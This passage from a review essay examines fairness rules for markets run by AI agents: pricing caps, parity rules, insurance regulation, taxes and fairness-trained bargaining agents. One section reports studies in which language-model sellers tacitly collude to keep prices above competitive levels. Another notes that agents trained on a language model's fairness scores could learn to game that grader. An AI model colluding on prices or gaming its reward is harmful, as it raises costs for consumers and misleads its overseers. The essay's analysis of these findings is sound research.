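where *η* sets how fast it learns. Suppose the shop accepts an application that would have had an 80% chance under group parity and a 40% chance under another rule. With *η* = 1, the odds in favour of group parity over the other rule double.

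Experiments tested this approach on credit card, income and diabetes data, with gender as the group, and on simulated mobile payments. Agents applied up to 40 times. In all four datasets, the gap in acceptance rates between groups was smaller than when the decision-maker published the actual rule, and at least as many qualified applicants were accepted, often more. The gap in equalised odds was also smaller than with either a public or a fully hidden rule.

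The experiments used simple linear rules and agents that updated their beliefs exactly according to the formula. Language-model agents might instead guess the rule from the wording of the announcement. The proposal also assumes that the listed rules produce noticeably different decisions, and that applicants can't find out the actual rule another way, such as from a former employee.

### What happens once agents learn the rule

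The benefit probably fades as applicants learn the rule. Lv and colleagues prove that, with enough feedback, agents' beliefs converge on the true rule. An agent that is certain of the rule has the same best response as if the rule had been published, so the gap should eventually approach its size under full publication. In the two-rule example, gaming stops being worthwhile when applicants think it has a 50% chance of success, but becomes worthwhile again once they are more than 75% sure it will succeed.

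The two main arguments for the proposal also conflict. It narrows the gap because agents are cautious while they don't know the rule, but it helps qualified applicants because agents learn the rule and aim for it correctly, so it can't keep the full benefit of both. The proposers' own tests at different learning speeds are consistent with this.

| Learning rate *η* | Gap after 5 rounds | Gap after 40 rounds | Acceptance of qualified applicants after 5 rounds | After 40 rounds |
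|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.170 | 0.188 | 0.545 | 0.573 |
| 0.1 | 0.181 | 0.193 | 0.553 | 0.590 |
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.196 | 0.561 | 0.597 |

More rounds and faster learning both widen the gap, but they also help qualified applicants. The increases are small, and the gap had almost stopped growing by round 40.

The main experiments don't show that it would stay there, because they used a learning rate of only 0.002. At that rate, the formula would move the odds between the true rule and a rival only from 1:1 to about 1.06:1, even after 40 decisions that were each twice as likely under the true rule. Agents that learn this slowly know little more at the end than at the start. Yet Lv and colleagues report that beliefs quickly converged on the true rule, which is hard to reconcile with such a low rate.

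Most people would take many years to make forty applications, so a list of possible rules might protect a lender for a long time if its applicants are people acting alone. An assistant that serves thousands of users could pool their results and identify the rule much sooner. The lender could then switch between the listed rules, but similar applicants would get different decisions depending on the week they applied. Switching would also create the situation that Shao and colleagues analyse, in which agents respond to old rules and the decision-maker makes more mistakes.

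### When some groups know more about the rule

How much a decision-maker reveals can affect groups differently even if everyone receives the same information. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) models agents that see a noisy version of a scoring rule and try to improve their scores, which is harder for some groups than for others.

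Suppose the model has one feature, and each unit of change in it adds 1 to the score, but an agent sees 1 plus random noise with standard deviation *σ*. Changing the feature by *d* costs *d*²/2 in group A and *d*² in group B. An agent that treats the noisy value as correct changes the feature too much when the noise is positive and too little when it is negative. Its average gain, after subtracting the cost, is (1 − *σ*²)/2 in group A and (1 − *σ*²)/4 in group B.

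Without noise, group A gains 0.5 and group B gains 0.25. As the noise grows, A's lead shrinks, because its members can change more easily and so waste more effort on bad information. The groups are equal at *σ* = 1, where both gain nothing, and beyond that A loses more than B.

Avasarala and colleagues point out that some noise is best for equality here, but that both groups do best under full disclosure. In their illustration with two features, the advantaged group gains 0.375 and the other gains 0.167 when the rule is public. When noise makes their gains equal, each group gains only about 0.034. This is levelling down, as with the parity penalty that halved the earnings of all the berry-gathering agents, and it is hard to recommend.

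Agents that allow for the noise waste less, because they give an unreliable signal less weight and rely more on their prior beliefs. The gap between groups then stays bounded, and it is often smallest at an intermediate level of disclosure. But groups can start with different beliefs, for instance if only one includes many people who have borrowed before.

*Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) models applicants who infer the rule from the results of others in their own group. If everyone an applicant can observe has the same value for some feature, the applicant can't work out how much that feature counts. For software agents, a group could be the customers of one provider. An assistant with a million past applications to study would know the rule much better than one that a user runs at home, and publishing the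 rule in full would remove that advantage.

### Rewarding improvement instead of gaming

An applicant can also pass by becoming more likely to repay, for example by paying off debts. In the standard model, every change counts as gaming, so a rule that prompts people to pay off debts looks as bad as one that prompts them to open extra credit cards.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) distinguishes features that cause a good outcome from features that are only correlated with it. Changing a causal feature improves the outcome, so a rule based on causal features can stay accurate after applicants respond to it, and it gives them a reason to do what the lender wants. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) similarly assumes that a rule can change applicants' features without changing how those features relate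 to the outcome.

Software agents make this distinction more useful because they can rewrite a covering letter in seconds but can't create two years of repayments. The shop should therefore give little weight to text that an agent can write, and get important facts from a bank or another source that the agent doesn't control. This won't make the groups equal if one of them has had fewer chances to build up a repayment record.

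Whether applicants game or improve also depends on the cutoff. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), each applicant chooses to game, improve or do nothing. Improving costs more than gaming but tends to raise the score more. Suppose gaming costs 0.2 and adds either 5 or 10 points with equal probability, while improving costs 0.5 and always adds 15.

| Points short of the cutoff | Payoff from gaming | Payoff from improving |
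|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 12 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

An applicant 4 points below the lender's cutoff will game the score. If the lender raises the cutoff by 4 points, that applicant will improve instead. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm that anticipates these responses therefore sets stricter cutoffs, even if it cares only about its own profit.

This complicates the case against strict cutoffs. In the bicycle shop, group B's applicants who score 55 can't reach 60 by gaming, but some might by really improving. If all of them did, the shop would accept 80% of group A and 40% of group B, and the gap would return to 40 points. But group B would have had to really improve to make the same gain that group A made by gaming, which takes less effort.

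Parity rules can also weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. For example, an applicant who is 8 points short of a lender's cutoff might have to improve to reach it. If the lender lowers the cutoff for the applicant's group by 4 points, the applicant is only 4 short and will game the score instead. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that this can happen even if the groups differ only because of past disadvantage and now have equal access to gaming and improvement. In their simulations, based on real credit score statistics, a firm that anticipated applicants' responses could meet the same parity requirement while preserving or strengthening the incentive to improve. But the firm needs to know what gaming and improving cost each group and how well each works, and cheaper software can change those figures quickly.

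A good cutoff may not be enough when gaming is very easy. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, note that earlier researchers could not solve this problem by designing a single classifier alone. They instead model a series of increasingly difficult and rewarding stages, with a classifier at each stage that can abstain when its confidence is low. A lender could do something similar by starting everyone with a small loan and offering larger ones to people who repay.

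A regulator could also limit how unequal the incentives are across groups. Efthymiou and colleagues let an outside party decide which kinds of effort are desirable, and require the rule to encourage that effort about equally in each group. A tighter limit can make the rule less accurate. In their experiments with census data, accuracy fell most when the groups already differed most in the features the outside party wanted people to improve.

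## Limiting price differences between competing sellers

A seller's agent that knows a lot about its customers can charge each of them a different price. This personalised pricing often looks unfair, especially when a shop charges loyal customers more than new ones for the same thing. A regulator could cap the difference between a seller's highest and lowest prices. Whether the cap helps customers depends heavily on competition, because competing sellers use low, targeted prices to win each other's customers.

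### Capping a single seller's prices

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing*, analyse a monopolist that knows the most each customer would pay and charges that amount. Every worthwhile sale happens, but the seller takes the whole surplus. They consider two caps. A difference cap limits the highest price minus the lowest to *ε*, and a ratio cap limits the highest markup over cost to *γ* times the lowest.

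Under either cap, the seller chooses a lowest price *L* and a highest price *H*. Customers who value the item above *H* pay *H*, those who value it between *L* and *H* pay the full amount they value it at, and those who value it below *L* don't buy.

Suppose customers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 dollars and the item costs nothing to supply. If the seller raises both *H* and *L* by a dollar, it gains a dollar from each customer who values the item above *H* and loses *L* dollars from each customer who no longer buys. These effects balance when 100 − *H* = *L*. If prices can differ by at most 50 dollars, the seller therefore charges between 25 and 75 dollars. The table gives average gains per potential customer, in dollars.

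| Rule | Prices | Customers who buy | Gain to customers | Gain to seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0 to 100 | 100% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Difference of at most 50 | 25 to 75 | 75% | 3.1 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| Ratio of at most 1.73 | 43 to 75 | 57% | 3.1 | 37.5 | 40.6 |
| One price for everyone | 50 | 50% | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |

Xu and colleagues prove that, for several common distributions of values, tightening either cap moves surplus to customers and shrinks the total. Under these distributions, a difference cap also leaves at least as large a total as a ratio cap for the same gain to customers, as the middle rows illustrate. A ratio cap is easier to apply across products with very different prices. It is also safer when a few customers would pay far more than the rest, because tightening a difference cap beyond a certain point can then make customers worse off.

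The model makes both caps look better than they are, because customers start with no surplus and so can't lose any. Even people who stop buying count as unharmed, since they were paying everything the item was worth to them. If the item is a medicine and some people would pay little because they are poor, a cap can exclude the people it was meant to help.

### Why competing sellers stop undercutting

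The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Algorithmic Pricing and Regulation* (2026) explains that a monopolist uses information about customers to extract more surplus, while competing sellers can use it to target customers who might switch sellers, which may push prices down.

Suppose two bicycle shops each have 100 loyal customers who will pay up to 20 dollars for a yearly service, which costs the shops nothing to provide. Customers will switch shops only if they save at least 11 dollars. If both shops charge their own customers 20 dollars, either shop can win over the other's customers by offering them the service for 9 dollars.

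Without a fairness rule, a shop can charge its own customers $20 and offer its rival's customers $9, which adds $900 to the $2,000 it already earns. But the rival can do the same, so each shop has to cut its price to keep its own customers. Since a rival could profit at any price above zero, each shop ends up charging its loyal customers about $11 and earning about $1,100.

Now suppose a regulator requires each shop to charge everyone the same price. A shop that poaches at 9 must also charge its own customers 9, which brings in 200 × 9 = 1,800 dollars instead of 2,000. So neither shop undercuts the other, and both charge 20. Unless the shops randomise their prices, this is the only equilibrium, because a shop that charged less and kept its customers could raise its price a little without losing them.

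The rule removes the price gap, but every customer pays about 9 dollars more than without it. This happens even though both shops are honest and comply fully, unlike in bilateral trade, where equal-surplus rules can fail because agents misreport.

Competitors engage in tacit collusion when they keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Firms usually do this because they fear that undercutting will start a price war. In the example, the shops would keep prices high even without that fear, because undercutting loses money immediately.

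*Fairness Regulation of Prices in Competitive Markets* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem with two firms and two similar markets, where customers in each market are loyal to a different firm. Each firm is tempted to charge its loyal customers a high price and offer a lower one in the other market, so the regulator limits the difference between each firm's two prices. Fu explains, as does the example in UNSW BusinessThink's *How banning loyalty penalties can help*, that undercutting may break the fairness rule, so the firms tacitly collude not to undercut each other.

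When competition is weak, limiting price differences can strengthen each firm's hold on its own customers and lead to high prices that harm consumers and society. A mild limit can make both firms and consumers better off when competition is intense.

In the bicycle shop example, the high price depends on customer loyalty. If customers would switch at 12 dollars instead of 9, a shop that charged everyone 12 would earn 2,400 dollars, so 20 dollars would no longer be an equilibrium price. If the shops are the same size, a one-price rule supports the high price only when customers need a discount of at least half before they switch.

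Consumers can gain from softer competition because it reduces switching, which is wasteful. If a customer leaves a shop charging $20 for one charging $9, and switching is $11 worth of trouble, the customer is no better off and the shops together earn $11 less. When many customers keep switching, a rule that discourages it leaves more surplus for firms and customers to share. Fu cites reduced switching as one reason consumers can benefit.

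### Mild rules, strict rules and price ceilings

A looser cap can preserve some of the incentive to undercut. The table shows what one bicycle shop earns by charging 9 to poach the other's customers while the other charges 20. The first shop would earn 2,000 if it didn't poach.

| Largest price gap allowed | Price to own customers | Price to rival's customers | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20 | 9 | 2,900 |
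| 5 | 14 | 9 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 2,000 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 1,800 |

With any cap above 2, a shop gains by poaching, so both shops charging 20 is no longer an equilibrium.

HKU Business School's *The Dark Side of Algorithms* describes follow-up research by Xiao Lei, Pin Gao and Zongsen Yang that also favours limiting price differences over banning them. They find that a partial limit can produce more social welfare than either a ban or no rule. They also suggest applying the rule at random, which could weaken collusion because a seller couldn't rely on the rule to stop its rival from poaching its customers.

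They think a complete ban is more likely to work when sellers offer nearly identical products, such as the same hotel room on several booking sites. Insurers' products differ more, so a ban is more likely to help them keep prices high.

Yang and colleagues propose combining the fairness rule with a price ceiling. If the bicycle shops had to charge everyone the same price and no more than 11, both would charge 11. Customers would then pay about as much as they would without the fairness rule. But the regulator would need a good estimate of the competitive price, and a ceiling set too low could drive sellers out.

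The effect of a fairness rule also depends on its form. Yang and colleagues find that limiting percentage discounts can raise prices, perhaps because a higher regular price allows a larger discount in dollars. They also find that fairness rules may widen the profit gap between large established firms and smaller entrants.

### A fairness rule among competing insurers

British insurers have faced a rule of this kind since January 2022, when they were barred from charging renewing home and motor customers more than equivalent new ones. HKU Business School points out that premiums soon had their largest monthly rise in more than eight years. That is consistent with the harm the theory predicts, but prices were rising quickly across the economy at the time, so the increase alone is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

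Economists at the Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator that introduced the rule, later tried to separate its effect from inflation and other influences. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the reforms lowered motor insurance prices by an average of £6.63 per policy and finds no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices. Neither result suggests that the rule caused widespread collusion, though a small increase in home insurance prices could have escaped detection.

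The reforms also made automatic renewals easier to cancel, which may have increased competition and caused part of the fall in motor prices. The results on insurance quality were mixed. For example, motor customers had to pay more of each claim themselves, so a lower premium didn't always mean a better deal.

The evaluation also shows why a regulator shouldn't judge fairness by the raw price gap.

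| Market | Gap before the reforms | Gap after the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Existing customers paid £95.38 more | Existing customers paid £49.17 more |
| Motor | New customers paid £20.76 more | New customers paid £109.19 more |

The price gap in motor insurance grew more than fivefold, but Chan and colleagues count this as a success. Existing motor customers cost much less to insure on average, and insurers had been overcharging them, which hid the difference. A cap on the raw gap would have preserved the unfair prices. A price rule therefore has to compare prices between customers who cost about the same to serve.

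### Language models as competing sellers

Researchers have also found that, in markets without fairness rules, language-model sellers can keep prices high by themselves through tacit collusion. These experiments do not show whether limiting price differences would make the collusion worse.

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) studied sellers that choose how much to produce. In a Cournot market, all sellers receive the same price, which falls as their total output rises. Each seller could also invest to lower its costs. The agents saw their own past decisions, costs and profits, along with total output and the market price, but didn't know the formulas behind them.

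In these markets, sellers could earn more by restricting output together, but each was tempted to produce more. The price was 100 divided by total output. Suppose two sellers each produce 50 units at a cost of 0.5 per unit, leaving aside what they spend on investment. The price is 1, and each earns 25. If both halve their output, the price doubles to 2 and each earns 37.5. If one then goes back to 50 units, the price falls to 1.33, and that seller earns 41.7 while the other earns 20.8.

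In nine runs of 300 periods, two GPT-4 agents kept output below the equilibrium level, sometimes producing about half of it. Average prices over the last 50 periods ranged from about 10% to more than 80% above the equilibrium price.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents restricted output deliberately. GPT-4 reached the equilibrium in every run against a seller that always played its equilibrium strategy, and against one that played a best response to the previous period. The agents also made nearly optimal investment decisions when they faced each other. These results make incompetence an unlikely explanation, but they don't establish that the agents understood that high prices would benefit them jointly. The agents may have been cautious about changing output while profits were good.

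A larger test used five sellers with market shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. When GPT-4 controlled all five, average prices were 12–32% above equilibrium. The four larger sellers restricted output, while the smallest produced more than its equilibrium amount and sometimes earned more than twice its equilibrium profit.

The researchers then forced the largest seller, or the two largest, to play a best response to the previous period's output. Prices fell in both cases, and they were close to equilibrium when the rule applied to the two largest sellers, which had 60% of the market. The remaining GPT-4 agents also moved closer to their equilibrium output.

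This remedy makes the dominant agents more narrowly self-interested, because they must produce more whenever doing so would immediately raise their profit. It would be hard to enforce, since the regulator would need to know each firm's costs and how prices respond to output. Deshpande and Jacobson acknowledge practical and legal obstacles. They ran each version only three times, with a model that is several generations old.

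More recent experiments had language models set prices directly, and the results varied greatly between models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in each market, using the cheapest model from each of four providers. Markets made up entirely of Claude or Gemini agents captured 72–79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly. DeepSeek agents captured 24% and GPT agents captured none, although GPT's prices drifted above the monopoly level rather than towards the competitive level.

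Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest price, were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, while markets that included Claude were less collusive than expected. The model that raised the price received the smallest share of the extra profit.

How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested agents selling identical goods in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. Other agents saw only summaries of past results and, every 25 or 50 periods, chose a range of prices and the probability of charging each. When these agents faced each other, they moved towards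 competitive prices. An audit that covers only the model and its prompt could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

Instructions also strongly affect prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that telling agents to avoid collusion brought prices close to cost and below the equilibrium price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues inserted worries about a price war into agents' written reasoning. The agents then set higher prices, which suggests that this fear helps sustain tacit collusion.

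A one-price rule could plausibly strengthen the effect. It removes the profit from targeted discounts, as in the bicycle example, and replaces many private offers with one price that rivals can easily follow. But agents that already charge close to the monopoly price have little room to raise prices further. Researchers could test this by running the same agents with two groups of loyal customers, with and without a cap on the price gap, and recording the average price as well as the gap.

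### Taxing unfair pricing

A tax lets sellers keep charging different prices if the profit is large enough. In the bicycle example, a shop that poaches earns 2,900 dollars instead of 2,000. If a regulator takes 20% of the profit of any shop with a price gap, the poaching shop keeps 2,320 and still gains from undercutting. At 40%, it keeps only 1,740, so the tax works like a ban. Undercutting is profitable only if the tax is below about 31%.

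In *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing*, Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated tax authority to set taxes. Each of four firms set a single price for two customer groups, one of which was more sensitive to price. The authority taxed firms according to the gap between the groups' buying rates and returned the money to customers as subsidies, with about two thirds going to the underrepresented group.

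Fairness, measured as 1 minus the gap in buying rates, rose from an average of 0.41 without intervention to 0.79, while average profit fell from 2.77 to 2.51. Profit multiplied by fairness was 13% higher than when firms chose prices to maximise that figure themselves, without taxes or subsidies. But the firms didn't compete for customers, so the experiment couldn't show whether the tax would weaken competition.

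Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*, added competition by simulating one market with two health insurers and another with five lenders. Each firm set separate prices for high-, middle- and low-income customers, and paid a lower tax rate if the three groups were about equally likely to buy from it. The researchers proved that limiting the gap between groups in the likelihood of buying from each firm also limits the gap in the likelihood of buying from no firm. The guarantee is loose, since a gap of 0.1 at each of five lenders could add up to 0.5 across the market.

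The table compares no tax, a simple tax that falls steadily as fairness rises, the learned tax, and full collusion. Profit is shown after tax, as a fraction of what colluding firms would earn. Fairness is 1 minus the largest gap between groups in the share of people who don't buy.

| Market | Policy | Profit | Fairness | People who don't buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | No tax | 0.697 | 0.821 | 13.7% |
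| Insurance | Simple tax | 0.642 | 0.895 | 12.0% |
| Insurance | Learned tax | 0.707 | 0.895 | 12.1% |
| Insurance | Collusion | 1.000 | 0.851 | 33.5% |
| Credit | No tax | 0.630 | 0.660 | 17.3% |
| Credit | Simple tax | 0.551 | 0.712 | 15.9% |
| Credit | Learned tax | 0.622 | 0.767 | 21.8% |
| Credit | Collusion | 1.000 | 0.709 | 39.5% |

Thibodeau and colleagues prefer the learned tax because, excluding collusion, it gives the highest product of profit and fairness. That score is a poor guide to what customers gain, because it counts firms' profits but ignores customers' surplus and the tax revenue. Full collusion scores higher than every other policy in both markets. It even looks fairer than untaxed competition, because high prices drive customers away more evenly.

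The learned tax may have pushed firms in that direction. Insurers earned slightly more after tax than with no tax, and the researchers suggest that the policy might act as "an implicit coordination device". In the credit market, the share of people without a loan rose by 4.5 percentage points. Low-income customers became more likely to borrow, but middle- and high-income customers became less likely to.

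In insurance, the simple tax looks at least as good for customers, since it achieved the same fairness and about the same coverage. In credit, it narrowed the gap less but let more people borrow. A tax authority trained to value customers' surplus and tax revenue as well as profit might choose a different schedule. Thibodeau and colleagues suggest comparing the surplus that each customer group receives, but even that comparison could reward reducing the better-off group's surplus without helping the other group.

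## Making the agents themselves fair

Division rules, parity rules, price caps and taxes change the agents' incentives but not the agents themselves. A designer can also instruct or train the agents to aim for fair deals. Such an agent has to cope with opponents that don't share its aim, and principals have to be willing to use it.

### Refusing an unfair offer

In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced in 1982, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. They split the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if it refuses. A responder that cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer should offer next to nothing. But people often refuse low offers, and many proposers make generous ones.

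Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explained this in 1999 with inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal results. In their model, a player who gets *x*ᵢ while the other gets *x*ⱼ has the payoff

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *α* max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − *β* max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0).

Here *α* measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and *β* how much it dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is no larger than *α* and lies between 0 and 1.

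Suppose the sum is 1 and the proposer offers a share *s* below one half. The proposer would keep 1 − *s*, which puts the responder behind by 1 − 2*s*. Accepting is worth *s* − *α*(1 − 2*s*) to the responder, and refusing is worth 0, since both then have nothing. The responder therefore accepts if

*s* ≥ *α*/(1 + 2*α*).

The agent accepts any offer when *α* = 0 and demands at least a third of the total when *α* = 1. It never refuses an equal split, however large *α* becomes.

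A selfish proposer that knows this will offer exactly a third to a responder with *α* = 1, because a lower offer earns nothing. If the bicycle's buyer has an agent like this, even a seller's agent that doesn't care about fairness can take at most two thirds of the surplus of 40, so the highest price it can get is 66.7 instead of 80.

A generous proposer, by contrast, with *β* above one half, will offer an equal split to anyone, since each unit it gives away reduces its own share by 1 and its lead by 2. This benefits whoever it meets but doesn't change how little a selfish proposer elsewhere can offer, which depends only on what responders accept.

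The refusal has to be credible, meaning that the responder would carry it out if it received a poor offer. People may refuse out of anger. A designer can get the same effect by writing a minimum share into an agent's instructions, if the other side knows about the minimum and the agent can't override it. Not every responder needs such a minimum. If a proposer can't tell responders apart, offering everyone a third earns it two thirds, while offering almost nothing earns it almost the whole sum, but only from those who accept. The higher offer earns more on average once more than a third of responders would refuse the lower one.

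Commitment can also produce unfair splits, since an agent that credibly refuses anything under 80% can get 80% from an opponent that prefers a little to nothing. An agent also needs to know the surplus to judge shares of it. If the bicycle seller's agent falsely claims a minimum of 60, the surplus appears to be 20, and a buyer's agent that demands a third of it will pay up to 73.3. The seller then gains 33.3 of the true surplus of 40.

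### Fair proposers and strict receivers

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models how either kind of fair agent might change people's behaviour over time. Its population has 100 human proposers, who offer either half or 10%, and 100 human receivers, who either insist on half or accept 10%. The AI proposers always offer half, and the AI receivers always insist on it. People copy others in their own role, including AI agents, and selection strength measures how strongly they favour copying higher earners.

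The payoffs explain most of the results. A fair offer always earns 0.5, while a low offer earns, on average, 0.9 times the fraction of receivers that accept it. Each strict AI receiver lowers that fraction, but a generous AI proposer doesn't change either payoff. Generous proposers also give receivers no reason to become stricter, because receivers that accept low offers earn just as much from fair offers as strict receivers do.

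When selection is weak (0.1), people copy others almost at random, and a single AI receiver is enough to make both human groups fair in the long run. A single AI proposer makes only the human proposers fair. These results are due more to the AI agents never changing their behavior than to anyone's earnings. When selection is strong (100), generous AI proposers have no effect, and Song and colleagues report that fairness takes hold with about 58 AI receivers.

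That number is doubtful. With 58 strict AI receivers and every person still accepting low offers, a low offer earns 0.9 × 100/158 = 0.57, which is more than a fair one. Low offers earn less than fair ones only with more than 80 AI receivers. Below that, fair offers can spread only if people repeatedly copy someone who earns less. By the model's formula, the chance that everyone ends up copying one fair proposer is about 1 in 10²⁹⁹ with 58 AI receivers and 1 in 10³¹⁵ with 57. Standard computer arithmetic stops working normally at about 10³⁰⁸, between those two figures, so the threshold may come from the calculation instead of the population. The advantage of receivers over proposers doesn't depend on the threshold.

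Song and colleagues also test a "discriminatory" AI proposer, which predicts what each receiver will accept and offers half only to those that would refuse less. They report that about eight of these are enough under strong selection. The same doubt applies, since with eight of them and only low offers from people, a strict receiver earns 0.037 on average and a lenient one 0.1. The design is also an odd candidate for a fair agent, because a selfish proposer with the same information would make the same offers, and people who accept little would get little until they learned to refuse.

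Language models may punish unfairness more strictly than they need to. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), people and four models watched someone divide 30 points and could then pay to wipe out that person's earnings. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models hardly ever punished an equal split but often punished one as slightly unequal as 16 to 14, and they were less sensitive to the cost than people were. For comparison, a responder in the ultimatum game would need an *α* above 7 to refuse 14 points out of 30.

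Insisting on half the surplus also makes deals fail when agents estimate the surplus differently, as in Xie's model. If the seller's agent offers half but the buyer's agent insists only on a third, they still trade unless the seller's estimate is more than 33% higher than the buyer's. A minimum somewhat below half therefore allows many more deals but gives up some protection.

### A fair agent arguing with a biased one

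Some fair agents can influence a decision only by arguing. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had two agents debate how to share intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight patients. One agent received documents describing an ethical framework. The other either received no such guidance or was told to favour certain demographic groups over medical need. The agents ran on two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, and held 600 debates of three rounds each.

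The table shows how well each agent's final plan served the patient it served worst, as a fraction of that patient's needs.

| Framework of the aligned agent | Aligned agent, against an unguided one | Aligned agent, against a biased one | Biased agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (largest total) | 0.504 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Egalitarian (least inequality) | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian (best result for the worst-off) | 0.668 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
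| Prioritarian (extra weight for the disadvantaged) | 0.743 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics (extra weight for the vulnerable) | 0.703 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

The aligned agent's plan was worse for this patient when the agent faced a biased opponent, and the biased agent's plan was worse still in every row. These scores don't support Chaki and colleagues' argument that debate can lead to a joint allocation fairer than either agent would have reached alone, because they rate each agent's plan separately. The aligned agent does seem to have had some influence, since the biased agent's score ranged from 0.061 to 0.503 depending on which framework it argued against. The size of that influence is unclear without a score for a biased agent that did not debate.

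The measure is also lenient because it counts a need as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource, even a single hour of nursing. Naming an ethical theory didn't reliably produce what the theory recommends. The Rawlsian agent was supposed to do as much as possible for the worst-off patient, but the prioritarian agent did more for the worst-off patient.

A hospital that used such a pair would still have to decide whose plan to follow. The aligned agent had no way to refuse a bad plan, and refusing would make little sense anyway, because patients would go untreated while the agents disagreed. When an agent has no acceptable way to refuse a plan, the fairness of the result depends on who makes the final decision.

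### Conceding is different from being fair

An agent that gives a lot away may look fair. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with language models and with a program written for the bargaining game they played. Groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. People earned real money for their gains.

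| Traders, with three chip colours | Typical offer | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| People | About as many chips as they asked for | 59% |
| GPT-4o | Often more chips than it asked for, up to five for one | 62% |
| Specially written program | Fewer chips than it asked for | 74–80% across all versions of the game |

GPT-4o matched people's total gains by making offers that other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted, although some of those offers would have left it worse off. It also traded chips away too early and then couldn't take better offers. The special program did best even though the others often refused its demands.

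People traded evenly with strangers they had little reason to impress, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. But trading one chip for one chip is only roughly fair. A player who values blue chips at 20 cents gains $1.50 by swapping five of them for five green ones, while another player who values blue chips at 55 cents gains only 25 cents from the same trade.

Each kind of trader played only against its own kind, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an agent that concedes meets one that bargains hard. Qian and colleagues expect the hard bargainer to exploit the other, and they suggest that training on cooperative conversations may have caused the concessions. Both language models in the main comparison date from 2024, and the profit-trained agents described earlier bargain much harder. But designers who ask for fairness still risk getting an agent that simply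 gives in. Such an agent shortchanges its own principal and gives opponents no reason to offer more next time.

### Rewarding fairness during training

Training can be more precise than an instruction to be fair, because the designer chooses what to reward. In *FairMarket-RL*, Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues (2025) trained agents for a simulated local energy market where households could sell electricity to each other. After each round, a language model read a summary of prices, sales and profits, then scored fairness to the buyer and fairness between the sellers, each between 0 and 1.

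A seller's ordinary reward was its profit, minus penalties for unsold stock and for demand that nobody met. With the fairness scores added, seller *i*'s reward became

*R*ᵢ = ordinary reward + *λ*₁*w*₁ × (average fairness to buyers) + *λ*₂*w*₂ × (fairness between sellers) × (*i*'s share of sales).

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the size of the two bonuses. The factors *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ began at zero and rose during training, so the agents learned to trade profitably first. The buyer's reward fell with its spending and with unmet demand, and rose with its own fairness score.

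The test ran for 20,000 rounds with two sellers and one buyer. While the fairness bonuses were off, the sellers raised prices at the buyer's expense. They cut their prices as the buyer-fairness bonus grew, and their profits converged after the second bonus took effect.

| | With fairness rewards | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness to the buyer | 0.88 | about 0.35–0.40 |
| Fairness between sellers | 0.87 | about 0.35–0.40 |
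| Demand met | 92% | about 70% |
| Profits | Both sellers' margins 24–26% | One seller earned about 35% more |

The first two rows are weak evidence, because the language model that supplied the rewards also graded the result. An agent trained this way could learn to do whatever that model scores highly. The narrow range of profit margins is more convincing, since it doesn't depend on the model's scores. The figure for demand is hard to reconcile with the set-up. Jadhav and colleagues describe it as the proportion of rounds in which the sellers met the buyer's full demand, but with the ranges they give for stock and demand, the sellers would have too little stock to do so in nearly half of all rounds.

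A seller's principal also receives no money from the 0.88 bonus its agent gets for treating the buyer well, and it could earn more by retraining the agent on profit alone. The method suits an operator that trains every agent in its market, because in other markets principals would have to choose to use the fair version themselves.

### The choice of which agent to send

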